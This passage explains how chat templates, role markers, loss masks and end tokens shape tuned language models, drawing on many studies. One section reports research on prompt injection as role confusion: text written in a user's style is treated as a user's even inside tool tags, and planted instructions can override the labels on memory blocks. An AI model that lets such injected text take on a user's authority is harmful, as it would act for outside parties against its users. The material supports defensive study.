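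*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers include tokens that pretraining doesn't use so they can fine-tune the model later without changing its tokenizer. The paper searched models for tokens with little or no training and found many of these spare ones. But it also found that tokens that should have been untrained often seemed to have appeared in the training data. The likely cause is that programmers' code and guides to language models contain the markers as text, and some tokenizers convert that text into the real reserved token. A base model's row for a marker may therefore hold little more than its random starting values, or it may already reflect some documents about chatbots.

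Tuning gives a marker's reserved form an influence beyond that of its characters. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared markers sent as reserved tokens with the same characters spelled in ordinary tokens. The reserved form had no clear advantage in any of the three base models (+0.15, −0.46 and −2.60 in raw next-token scores), but tuning shifted all three towards it (+7.82, +0.68 and +0.33).

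### What fine-tuning teaches at each position

The model predicts each token from the position before it. At the line break that ends the first assistant header, it learns to predict "Hello". At "Hello" it learns to predict " user", and at " user" the end-of-turn token. With the mask in the table, 13 of the 35 tokens count towards the loss. This doesn't directly train the model to write the user's messages or to open its own turn, which the program opens for it.

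Tokens with a 0 in the mask remain in the input as context, as Raschka points out. To make "Hello" more probable after the header, training adjusts everything the prediction depended on, including the vectors of the opening marker and the role name. The opening marker can therefore acquire a function even though the model never learns to write it.

The contributor's mask also includes the line break after each end-of-turn token. In use, the model never writes this line break because the program has already stopped. Including it probably makes little difference, but other choices matter more. On Hugging Face, the Qwen team declined to build the mask into the official template. The team argued that the right mask depends on the purpose of the training, because some developers want to leave out the reasoning and others want to include the user's messages. Another participant posted a version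 that trains on only the last reply.

The template and the mask are separate choices, so a correct template can be paired with a wrong mask. If the assistant header is included in the loss, the model may learn to write a header that the program also inserts. If the end marker is wrong, the model may go on to write another user turn.

Further training that ignores the template can also damage a tuned model. *The Future of Facts* (2026) aimed to teach tuned models new facts from plain sentences. Training on the sentences without a template made the models much worse at following instructions. The final method presented every sentence as a user's message and never used the assistant's turn. This may have worked because the models learned the sentences as things that users write, which left their prediction of assistant turns mostly unchanged.

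### Why the wrong template does harm

Two models tuned from the same base model can need different templates. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, both tuned from Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts tags around the user's messages, while Zephyr-7B's puts a role marker before every message. Hugging Face warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

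This happens because tuning reduces the loss by making a good reply probable after one particular sequence of tokens. After a different sequence, the model relies on whatever carries over from tuning, and some of a base model's uncertainty returns. Some of the symptoms Raschka lists, such as repeating the user's words, writing both sides of the conversation and stopping in the wrong place, are also common in base models. Others, such as printing role markers in the reply, come from the tuning itself.

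Small models can fail completely when prompted in the wrong format. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model tuned with plain Portuguese headings for the instruction and the response. When the developers tried the formats of other chat models, the model went off topic. Its vocabulary has no reserved tokens for those formats, so it received their markers as unfamiliar strings of punctuation. The developers advise users to copy the Portuguese headings word for word and never to use a chat template.

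In larger models the effect varies. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tested several tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on requests with conditions that a program could check, such as an exact length. Each model received the requests once in a common plain-text format and once in its own template. Meta's version met the exact length 47.7% of the time in plain text and gained 31.2 percentage points with its template. The Tülu 3 project's version, which had only supervised fine-tuning, went from 4.4% to 4.6%. When the requests combined several conditions, the same Tülu version improved from 29.0% to 33.1%. A model may therefore follow instructions in another format and still do much better in its own template.

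The chat template sometimes makes results worse. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models, including the tuned Qwen3-8B, on 200 mathematics questions, with one worked example in each prompt. Applying the template lowered accuracy for all six. A model can follow a worked example by continuing its pattern, which doesn't require the assistant role that the template sets up.

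Where the examples go inside the template can matter more than whether there are any. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions. The model got about 88% right with no examples. With two solved examples in the same block of text as the question, accuracy fell to 36.6% under one wording of the instructions. With the same wording, accuracy was 89.5% when each example was an earlier turn, with a user's question and an assistant's answer. Both prompts contained the examples, but only the second marked the first two questions as already answered. Falcon3-3B, another model, did about equally well either way.

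### Tags without meaning

The markers in most templates contain words such as "user" and "assistant". These words appear in many of the documents used to train a base model, so tuning might work by making the model use what it learned from conversations with an assistant.

Hewitt and colleagues tested this by replacing the two words in their tags with the letters A and B. They trained Llama-2-7B on answers alone, without the questions, and compared it with a model tuned as usual on questions and answers. In comparisons scored by a judge model, the answers-only model won 43.3% of the time with the normal tags and 41.8% with the letters. The untuned base model won 2.4% of the time. The words may help slightly, but they can't explain most of the improvement.

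Developers can choose the markers fairly freely before tuning, but the choice is fixed afterwards because the model has learned its behaviour with those particular tokens. An assistant made by prompting a base model has had no such training on its labels, so it must infer who is speaking and what comes next from the labels' meaning and any examples in the prompt.

### A tuned model can still write the user's messages

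Computing the loss only on the assistant's turns does not remove a model's ability to write the user's turns. Xu and colleagues showed this in *Magpie* (2024) by giving tuned models only the opening of a user's turn, which would be the first three tokens in the Qwen3 sequence above. The models then wrote plausible user questions, which the team collected as training data for other models.

This is the same next-token prediction that a base model does. After a user header, the likely text is something a user would write. If the developers masked the users' messages during tuning, the model must have learned to write such questions mainly in pretraining, and the word "user" in the header may be enough to prompt one. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's coin toss, which also took place in the user's message, suggests that tuning can change what a model writes there.

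A model that takes turns can still write both sides of a conversation. In normal use it writes one message and then the end-of-turn token, which tuning has made probable at that point, and the program stops generation there. If the program instead ended the prompt with a user header, the same model would write the user's next question.

### From plain labels to reasoning and tool sections

The "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels in Anthropic's 2021 prompt were ordinary text, so a user who pasted in an interview with the same labels could have confused both the model and the program. Some later tuned models kept this style. DeepSeek-7B-Chat, one of five models whose templates *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) compares, still uses the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:".

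In 2023, OpenAI published ChatML, which uses reserved tokens to mark turn boundaries, and Qwen and others adopted it. In the format Meta documents for Llama 2, from the same year, reserved tokens separate the exchanges, while plain-text tags enclose the user's messages and the system message. Llama 2 needs no assistant header because the tag that closes a user's message also shows that a reply comes next. Llama 3 switched to reserved tokens for all of these boundaries in 2024. Llama 4 kept a similar layout but renamed the header and end-of-turn tokens, so a prompt formatted for Llama 3 is in the wrong format for Llama 4. Meta also lists a fourth role for Llama 4, tool, for the output of programs that the model calls.

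Later templates also divide turns into sections for tool use and reasoning. In Qwen3's format, the system message lists the available tools, and the model writes a call in a marked section of its turn. The program runs the tool and returns the result in a marked section of a user turn, whereas Llama 4 has a separate role for tool results. Qwen3's reasoning goes in its own section before the answer.

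Most templates write the conversation out as text and leave the tokenizer to find the markers. If a user types a marker as an example when asking about chat templates, the tokenizer may turn it into the real reserved token. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI released in July 2026, instead uses a Python program that assembles the token sequence directly, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). The program inserts the markers itself and treats anything from a user or a tool as ordinary text. Kimi K3's output also has separate regions for reasoning, answer text and tool calls.

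## The same words under different roles

Hewitt and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" in their tags with two letters, with little loss, so tuning can give almost any marker a function. Researchers identify that function by changing only the label or template around a text and comparing what the model does.

### Talking about itself, with and without the template

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compares how models refer to themselves under three conditions: a base model given a prompt as plain text, its tuned version given the same plain text, and the tuned version given the prompt inside its chat template. The first two conditions differ only in the weights and the last two only in the format, which separates the effect of tuning from the effect of the template.

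The experiment used eight pairs of models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered forty prompts ten times per condition. Ten prompts invited self-reference, for example by asking the model to describe what happens computationally as it writes. Ten were unusual, such as a request from aliens with no concept of software to explain what it is. Ten left the model free to write anything, and ten were factual questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored how strongly each output referred to the model that wrote it, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (strongly).

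| Prompts | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting self-reference | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| Unusual | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.58 |
| Free | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Factual | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

When the prompt invited self-reference, nearly half of the total rise (0.55 of 1.18) appeared without the template, compared with almost none (0.05 of 0.59) when the prompt was free. A tuned model given "There is no user request. Generate." as plain text rarely mentions itself, much like a base model, but it sometimes does when the same words are inside the template.

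The judge also recorded a disclaimer voice and an experiential voice. In the disclaimer voice, the speaker denies or limits its inner life or abilities, as in "As an AI, I don't have feelings". In the experiential voice, the speaker claims to have an inner experience, as in "I feel" or "I wonder". When asked what it feels like to be itself, the tuned Gemma 2 9B produced a denial of any feelings with the template, but without it produced a description of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me".

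On the prompts that invited self-reference, base models used the disclaimer voice in 12% of outputs and the experiential voice in 5.5%. Tuned models used both more often in plain text, at 36% and 15%. Adding the template raised the disclaimer voice to 53% and cut the experiential voice to 1%. This fits the persona selection model, since plain text leaves open who is speaking and the template nearly settles it. But the template adds all the markers at once, and some templates also insert a default system message, so the experiment can't show which part caused the change.

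Maczan then looked for the disclaimer voice inside three of the tuned models. Maczan took the average activity at a middle layer when the model was disclaiming and subtracted the average when it was not, which gives a disclaimer direction v. Steering adds this direction by replacing the activity h at each generated token with h + 2v, or subtracts it by using h − 2v. The table shows the share of outputs with a disclaimer.

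| Tuned model | Plain text | Plain text, v added | Template | Template, v added | Template, v subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

Adding the direction in plain text raised the rate of disclaimers to at least the template's level in all three models. The template may therefore work partly by pushing activity along this direction, although similar rates don't prove that the mechanism is the same. A random direction of the same length had little effect in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen it lowered disclaimers by 25 percentage points, more than subtracting the real direction did, so Qwen's fall from 40% to 30% after that subtraction is not evidence that the real direction matters. Qwen's increases when the real direction was added are stronger evidence, because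 the random direction lowered disclaimers.

Subtracting the disclaimer direction had little effect on the experiential voice, so the disclaiming and experiential voices are not opposite ends of one scale. The same weights give different reports in different formats, which complicates the study of what models report about their inner lives.

### One wrong statement in four places

A template changes many things at once, but in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) changed only the label on a single statement. They let a model reason through a problem, planted a wrong step in its reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept the problem if the model continued for two turns without objecting. Then they told the model to audit its reasoning and name and correct any intermediate result that looked wrong.

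In the baseline condition, the wrong statement stood only in the model's own reasoning. In the others, an exact copy also appeared before the audit instruction as a user's message (with or without "Wait," in front), as the output of a calculator tool, or inside a block tagged "memory" in a system message. A judge model decided whether the continuation explicitly identified the statement as wrong. Nine models and three kinds of problem gave twelve combinations, with thirty problems in each. Six of them show the range:

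| Model and problems | Own reasoning only | Copy from user | Copy from tool | Copy in system memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

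At least one of the new labels raised the rate significantly in ten of the twelve combinations. The two exceptions started at 77% and 67%, which left less room for improvement. In a smaller check, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, flagged the error every time, wherever it appeared.

To test whether a copy helps simply by drawing attention to the mistake, Chen and colleagues put a second copy inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning, and the rate rose by only 7 points. They also varied the wrapping around the copy. The rate rose from 17% to 33% with bare brackets, to 40% with an XML-style tag but no role, and to 70% with the memory block in a system message. A visible boundary accounts for about 23 of the 53 points gained, and the system role and the word "memory" together account for the other 30. A nonsense word in place of "memory" worked less well in the same role, so the role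 doesn't account for all 30 points.

The size of the effect also depends on the wording of the audit instruction. Across five versions, the memory block's advantage ranged from 7 to 53 points.

The labels mostly changed what the models wrote about the error and made no significant difference to the accuracy of their final answers. In the baseline, the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help, and the rate fell to 3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack "addressability", the ability to treat a statement in their own reasoning as an object they can name and reject. They suspect that instruction tuning is the cause, because it rewards responses to other people's messages far more than responses to the model's own thoughts. They tested no base models, so this is a guess.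 A base model might well show some of the same asymmetry, since people in ordinary documents contradict each other more readily than themselves.

The asymmetry also appeared in reverse. On arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had originally solved, it adopted a wrong statement 83% of the time when the statement was planted in its own reasoning, but at most 3% of the time when the same statement came from a user, a tool or the memory block.

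### When style and label disagree

The planted statements were short and had little style of their own, unlike most real messages. Users make requests, web pages describe things, and a model's reasoning is full of phrases like "The user wants". A base model without labels has to infer who is writing from these cues. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these cues still influence a tuned model that has labels.

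Their instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from a network's internal activity. If a simple probe succeeds, the activity carries information about that property in an accessible form. In its usual form, a linear probe learns a vector w_r and a number b_r for each role r, and turns the activity h_t at token t into probabilities:

P(r | h_t) = exp(w_r · h_t + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h_t + b_s),

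where the sum runs over all the roles s. Ye and colleagues used five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant's answer and tool output.

To train the probe, the team took 1,250 passages from collections of pretraining text and wrapped each one in the tags of all five roles in turn. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could only use the tags to tell the roles apart. Real conversations would have been poor training data because text inside a user tag nearly always sounds like a user, so the probe could have learned the style, the tag or both.

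They then applied the probe to a gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. The reasoning still scored 83% when they removed all the tags, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside a user tag. In that last case, the probe gave the reasoning a 2% probability of being user text.

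The result held for other roles and models. The team took 200 real conversations and moved the users' text into tool tags. In four models, the probes still gave that text a 76–88% probability of coming from a user, and never more than 20% of coming from a tool. Style and tag shift the network's activity in the same direction, and style has the larger effect. This would be expected if tuning had built its roles on the base model's existing ability to tell writers apart, though the team didn't probe base models to check.

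Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that role boundaries dissolve inside the model. The probes can't quite show that, because each probe finds only one set of directions that separates the tags in neutral text. Style could move the activity along those directions while the network still encodes the tag elsewhere.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found evidence for such a record in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They placed neutral descriptions of about fifty to sixty-five tokens in an assistant, user or system message. In 13 of 25 tuned models, the assistant version produced internal activity distinct from that of the other two. Seven of those 13 models, but none of the other 12, could also identify which messages were their own. Asked who wrote the message, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 when the message was labelled assistant and at most 0.07 otherwise.

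Li and colleagues then edited the activity in six of the seven models. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions differed most, and replaced the assistant version's values along those directions with the user version's. The rate of "you" fell to 7% or less in every case. The models could still report the last number in the message, so the edit had not simply damaged their ability to read it.

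The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, because a model can use the label and still follow a stronger cue when the two conflict. Both studies included gpt-oss-20b. It identified its own messages in neutral text, where only the label could help, but its activity followed style in the gardening conversation, where style and label conflicted.

Nor does tuning with a chat template guarantee that a model keeps track of its own messages. Twelve of the 25 models did not set them apart. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B were among the twelve, although they share an architecture with Qwen3.8-27B, so the difference must come from training. Li and colleagues conjecture that it comes from reinforcement learning on agent tasks, where a model has to tell its own records from everything else. Even in Qwen3.8-27B, the role name was not the main cue. Its template puts an empty reasoning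 block before the assistant's earlier messages, and when the researchers removed the block, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. (When the model reasoned before answering, it still said "you" 63% of the time.)

The speaker can also change within a single turn. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) compares an assistant's ordinary replies, roleplay and stories using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features. The personas it played kept the core features of the Assistant, but the characters in its stories lacked them. A tuned model writes both under the assistant label, so the label cannot explain the difference.

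### A role as a rank

Developers nevertheless use role labels to settle whose instructions count. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source:

| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec |
| System | OpenAI's system messages and system-level rules in the Spec |
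| Developer | Messages from the developer of an application, and the Spec's defaults at this level |
| User | Messages from the user, and the Spec's defaults at this level |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context alone can override |
| No authority | Assistant messages, tool output and quoted text |

If a developer limits an assistant to cooking and a user asks for tax advice, the developer's instruction takes precedence. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence. An instruction in a web page fetched by a tool has no authority by default, but a higher level can give it some, as when a user asks the model to follow the steps on that page. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised version of the spec on October 29, 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI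 Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

The ranking works only if the model recognizes each message's label and gives it the right weight. The experiments show that labels do affect the model, but their weight doesn't follow the ranking. In Chen and colleagues' test, models challenged a false statement far more often in a system message, near the top of the hierarchy, than in their own reasoning. This doesn't violate the hierarchy, which covers instructions and not factual claims, but it means that models learn more from a label than its rank, including whose statements to dispute. Similarly, Ye and colleagues write that roles began as a formatting trick for getting answers and now also signal trust, possible threats, the assistant's identity and the kind of text to write.

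Style is a more serious problem. A request in a web page has no authority under the hierarchy, but if it reads like something a user wrote, the network may represent it as a user's, and a model that acts on that representation will give it a user's authority. Position also matters. Ye and colleagues found that the further text was from the beginning, the less it registered as a system message, and that inserting system tags made no difference. The last instruction in a developer's long system message may therefore carry less weight than the first.

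Ordinary training conversations do little to correct this, because users' messages nearly always carry both the user label and a user's style, and a model can reach the same low loss by relying on either. Ye and colleagues had to remove this overlap before they could train their probes. To make a model rely on the label, developers would need examples in which label and style disagree, such as a tool result containing a request that the model correctly does not act on. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target for behaviour, and says one reason models miss it is that training can produce the right outputs for unintended reasons.

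A role label therefore protects less than a file permission, which an operating system enforces whatever the file contains. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false statement from the memory block 3% of the time by default, but 70% of the time after a one-sentence instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it. If an application needs a guarantee, the surrounding program has to provide it, for instance by restricting which tools the model can call.

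## Why a base model runs on past the end of its answer

The surrounding program also has to cut off a base model's output where the answer ends. Suppose a developer gives a model like GPT-3 the line "Q: What is the capital of France?" followed by a line that begins with "A:". The label makes an answer likely, and the model writes "Paris". It will often then continue the quiz with another question, such as "Q: What is the capital of Germany?" To get a single answer, the developer sets "Q:" as a stop string, which ends generation when the model starts a second question.

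### Stop strings

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, needed five stop strings to test Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on Python files but not as an assistant. Each test gave Codex the opening of a function and a description of what the function should do. Generation stopped at any new line that began with "class", "def", "#", "if" or "print", because Codex would otherwise go on to write more functions or statements. These strings work because Python indents the body of a function, so an unindented "if", for example, must be outside it.

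Given only the first line of a function called "mean", InCoder, another code model, wrote that function and then others for the variance, the standard deviation and more. It could have continued to its limit of 2,048 tokens. *MultiPL-E* (2022), which reports this example, tests models in many programming languages and uses different stop strings for different languages.

The same method works for survey questions. QSTN's *Guide*, the manual for a program that surveys language models, asks the small base model Qwen3-0.6B-Base what it would most enjoy doing on a quiet afternoon, with four lettered options. Without a cue, the model continued with a remark about answering each option with a percentage. When the prompt ended in "Answer: (" and the program stopped generation at the closing bracket, the output was just "A".

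In all these cases the model marks the end of its answer by starting something else. A stop string lets the program detect this, but the developer has to guess what the model will write next. If the stop string is "Q:", the program misses the end of the answer when the model writes "Question 2:" instead, and it cuts short any correct answer that contains "Q:".

### What the end-of-text token marks

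Pretraining data have their own ending signal, an end-of-text token that developers put after each document before joining the documents together. For GPT-3, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI packed short documents together into 2,048-token training sequences. The network could read across the boundaries between documents, so it had to learn from the end-of-text token that the text before it was unrelated to the text after it.

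Some developers still prepare data in much the same way. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) describes one continuous stream of documents, which the training program cuts at fixed intervals regardless of where documents begin and end. If s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the tokens of the stream and each sequence has T tokens, the i-th input and its targets are

input: s_{iT}, …, s_{iT+T−1}
targets: s_{iT+1}, …, s_{iT+T}.

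The targets are the same tokens shifted by one place. In an invented stream, a recipe might follow a quiz page:

| Token just read | Token to predict |
|---|---|
| "Paris", an answer in the middle of the quiz | Line break before the next question |
| "Lisbon", the last answer in the quiz | End-of-text token |
| End-of-text token | "Preheat", the first word of the recipe |

A quiz page has many answers but only one end-of-text token, so the model learns to predict that token at the end of the page. After most answers, the correct prediction is another question.

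The last row shows why the end-of-text token doesn't stop generation by itself. If the program ignores the token, the loop continues and the model starts an unrelated document. In the mathematical account by Baptista and colleagues, only padding, a filler token that brings a sequence up to a fixed length, can follow an end token. A network trained on joined documents has not learned this rule, so the program has to stop when the end-of-text token appears.

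### The probability of stopping

How likely a base model is to stop after an answer depends on the documents that contain such answers. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, a set of lecture notes, give the exact relation. Let p(y) be the probability that a document is exactly the text y, and let π(y) be the probability that it begins with y. To get π(y), add up the probabilities of y followed by every possible continuation z, including no continuation at all:

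π(y) = Σ_z p(yz).

Every document that is exactly y also begins with y. The probability that a document ends after y, given that it has begun with y, is therefore

p(end | y) = p(y) / π(y).

If 1,000 documents began with the question about France and its answer, and 30 of them ended there, the probability of ending after the answer would be 0.03.

Suppose a base model has learned about quizzes from pages with 20 question-answer pairs each. Each page has 20 places where an answer ends, and the page ends at only one of them. A model that could count the pairs from the top would give the end-of-text token a probability of 0 after each of the first 19 answers and 1 after the 20th. In practice, pages vary in length, and cutting the stream at fixed intervals often removes the top of a page. A model that can't determine how far down the page it is should give the token a probability of 1/20 after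 every answer.

If a model has a constant probability q of stopping after each answer, it writes exactly n answers with probability (1 − q)^{n−1} · q, and 1/q answers on average. The table compares q = 0.05 with q = 0.99, which a model might reach after tuning.

| | q = 0.05 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first answer | 5% of the time | 99% of the time |
| Average number of answers | 20 | 1.01 |
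| Writes more than 20 answers | 36% of the time | practically never |
| Program always takes the most probable token | may never stop | stops after the first answer |

The last row describes greedy decoding. If a line break has a probability of 0.9 after each answer and the end-of-text token has 0.05, the program picks the line break every time.

The 0.05 is the right prediction for these pages, and more pretraining on them would only bring the model closer to it. A stronger base model may therefore run on as often as a weak one, unless the prompt resembles a document that ends after one answer.

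Results on real stories are similar. In *Semantics of the Unwritten*, Bai, Shi and colleagues (2020) took stories from Reddit and measured the probability that a small English GPT-2 gave to the end-of-text token where each story ended. They report this as perplexity, which for a single token is one divided by its probability. The perplexity was about 296 when the paragraphs ran together and 103 when line breaks separated them, equivalent to probabilities of roughly 1 in 300 and 1 in 100. When a line break also followed the last paragraph, it was over 26,000, presumably because more text nearly always follows a line break in GPT-2's training data. A few very improbable endings can greatly raise averages like these, so the typical probability may be higher.

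### How fine-tuning teaches a model to stop

In supervised fine-tuning, every example answer ends in an end-of-turn token. The formula for p(end | y) still applies, but now to the fine-tuning examples. If y is a formatted question with its complete answer, almost every example that begins with y also ends the turn there, so p(end | y) is close to 1. It is lower when one answer is the beginning of another. For instance, if half the examples answer "Paris." and the other half go on to mention the Seine, the model should stop after "Paris." about half the time. Reinforcement learning can later make answers longer or shorter.

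When the loss mask is 1 for the end-of-turn token, training raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − p(end), where p(end) is the probability the model assigns to that token. The increase is large when p(end) is 0.05 and almost zero when it reaches 0.99.

Bai and colleagues tested the effect of end tokens on a 1.5-billion-parameter Chinese version of GPT-2 whose pretraining data contained no end token. They fine-tuned it on 1,615 school essays about people such as relatives and teachers, then had it complete other essays.

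| Fine-tuning | Completions that ended | Perplexity of the end token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | not applicable |
| Essays without end tokens | 0% | not applicable |
| Essays with end tokens | 76.41% | 22.15 |
| The same, with a separator between paragraphs | 90.26% | 8.92 |
| The same, with a token after every paragraph | 93.07% | 2.74 |

Fine-tuning without end tokens improved the essays, which shared more words with the human-written ones, but none of them ended. A small number of essays with end tokens was enough to make most completions stop. Marking the paragraphs probably helped because it showed the model the few places where an essay can end.

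A developer can reproduce the second row by accident. Training programs process several examples at once and add padding to the shorter ones, and the loss mask leaves the padding out. Many base models come without a padding token, so developers often use the end token instead. If the program then masks every token with that id, it also masks the real ending:

| Part of the example | Correct mask | Mask that excludes the padding id |
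|---|---|---|
| "Paris", "." | 1 | 1 |
| End token after the answer | 1 | 0 |
| End tokens used as padding | 0 | 0 |

The tuned model gives good answers but keeps generating text after they are complete. The training loss doesn't show this problem because it excludes the token that marks the end of an answer, which the model has failed to learn.

In *How to convert from base to instruct*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user reported that after they tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model, its answers were fine but it never produced the end-of-turn token. Editing the configuration files hadn't helped, and the user wondered whether the model needed days more training. A reply explained that editing those files can't train a model to stop, and advised the user to end every training example with the token and leave it unmasked. The user hadn't posted the training code, so this was only a likely diagnosis.

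The configuration does matter when the model produces a correct end-of-turn token. It sets which token the program halts on, and if it lists only the end-of-text token, the program will continue past the end-of-turn token and let the model start writing the user's next message. A developer can tell the two faults apart by looking for the end-of-turn token in the raw output.

### Texts that never end

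A model may fail to stop even if the end token always has some probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of stopping is 1/4 at the first token, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The probability of never stopping is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

A model's probability of stopping can fall so fast that half of all its texts go on forever. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition that rules this out. If the end token's probability is always at least some fixed ξ > 0, the probability that a text continues past t tokens is at most (1 − ξ)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. Common network designs keep their internal activity within bounds, which guarantees such a minimum.

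The guarantee holds only when the program samples from the whole vocabulary, but most programs discard improbable tokens at each step. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token, top-k sampling keeps the k most probable, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. If the program discards the end token at every step, the text never ends. Welleck and colleagues proved that this can happen by constructing a network that always ranks the end token last.

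Ordinary networks also run on. The team trained two types of small recurrent network, a simple one and an LSTM, on Wikipedia sentences that each ended in an end token. They then counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sentence. None did when the team sampled from the whole vocabulary, but with greedy decoding, 12.35% of the simple network's continuations did, as did 1.53% of the LSTM's. The team also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia passages that all ended in an end token, and 37.91% of its greedy continuations reached the 500-token limit.

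Including an end token in the loss is therefore not always enough to make a model stop. Some of the endless texts were loops, such as a list that kept repeating the title "The One". In such a loop, the model keeps returning to the middle of a phrase, where an ending is improbable. A chat model probably has an easier task, because it is clearer when a question has been answered than when a passage about history is complete.

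Welleck and colleagues proposed a self-terminating model, which calculates the end token's probability separately from the other tokens':

p_t(end) = 1 − s₁ · s₂ · … · s_t.

The network chooses each s, but none may exceed 1 − ε, where ε is a small number set by the developer. The product can only shrink, so the probability of ending rises at every step and approaches 1. With this change, every greedy continuation from GPT-2 ended within the limit. The cost was worse prediction, with perplexity on Wikipedia rising from 20.92 to 27.25. (Hewitt and colleagues later gave a base model a simple rule that slowly raises the end token's probability.)

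Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, explain the cost with two sentences, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." The first could end after "boy". Once a comma follows, the probability of ending should fall sharply, but the self-terminating model can't lower it. Their version makes only the minimum rise:

p_t(end) = s_t + (1 − s_t) · (1 − (1 − ε)^t).

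Here s_t can take any value between 0 and 1, so the probability can rise after a full stop and fall again when the next sentence begins.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 ten times with each method and counted greedy continuations longer than 1,000 tokens. With ε = 0.00001, the new model predicted text as well as an ordinary one (perplexity 20.69 against 20.72). However, 23% of its continuations were over the limit, compared with 27% for the ordinary model, a difference within the variation between runs. With ε = 0.0005, only 7% were over the limit, but perplexity rose to 21.63.

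The smaller ε did so little because the formula gives a minimum of only about 1% after 1,000 tokens and 50% after about 69,000, while GPT-2 can handle only 1,024. The proof that every text ends is correct, but the ending may come too late to be useful. Changing the program to sample from the two most probable tokens at each step, instead of always taking the most probable one, worked better. Even the ordinary model then produced no continuations over the limit.

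### End tokens and the length of a text

Learning when to stop can also change how a network handles the rest of a text. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of small networks on the same sequences, but included end tokens for only one network in each pair. The sequences consisted of two kinds of brackets, nested up to a fixed depth, and the test was to close each bracket with the right kind. Both networks did this perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. On sequences about ten times longer, with brackets up to six deep, the network trained with end tokens scored 0.68 out of 1 and the other scored 0.98.

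The likely cause is that a network keeps track of its position in the sequence to predict the end. Its internal activity becomes disorganised at positions beyond those in training. The team found a similar difference when networks translated commands such as "walk left twice" into lists of actions. They trained the networks on short lists and tested them on longer ones, supplying the correct length so that only the content mattered. The LSTM trained with end tokens got 18% of the lists exactly right, and the one trained without them got 61%.

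In German-to-English translation, networks trained with and without an end token showed little consistent difference. Newman and colleagues suspect that real sentences contain other clues to their length, so networks learn to track length either way. The large effects may therefore be specific to artificial tasks.

They also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the bracket networks that had never seen an end token. The classifier detected points where a sequence could end, meaning every bracket was closed, with 100% accuracy at the training lengths and 92–100% accuracy on longer sequences. A network can thus distinguish complete from incomplete sequences without learning to stop. Brackets are much simpler than answers, but a base model that writes "Q:" immediately after "Paris" seems to have made a similar distinction. Fine-tuning may mostly connect the end token to a distinction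 the model already represents.

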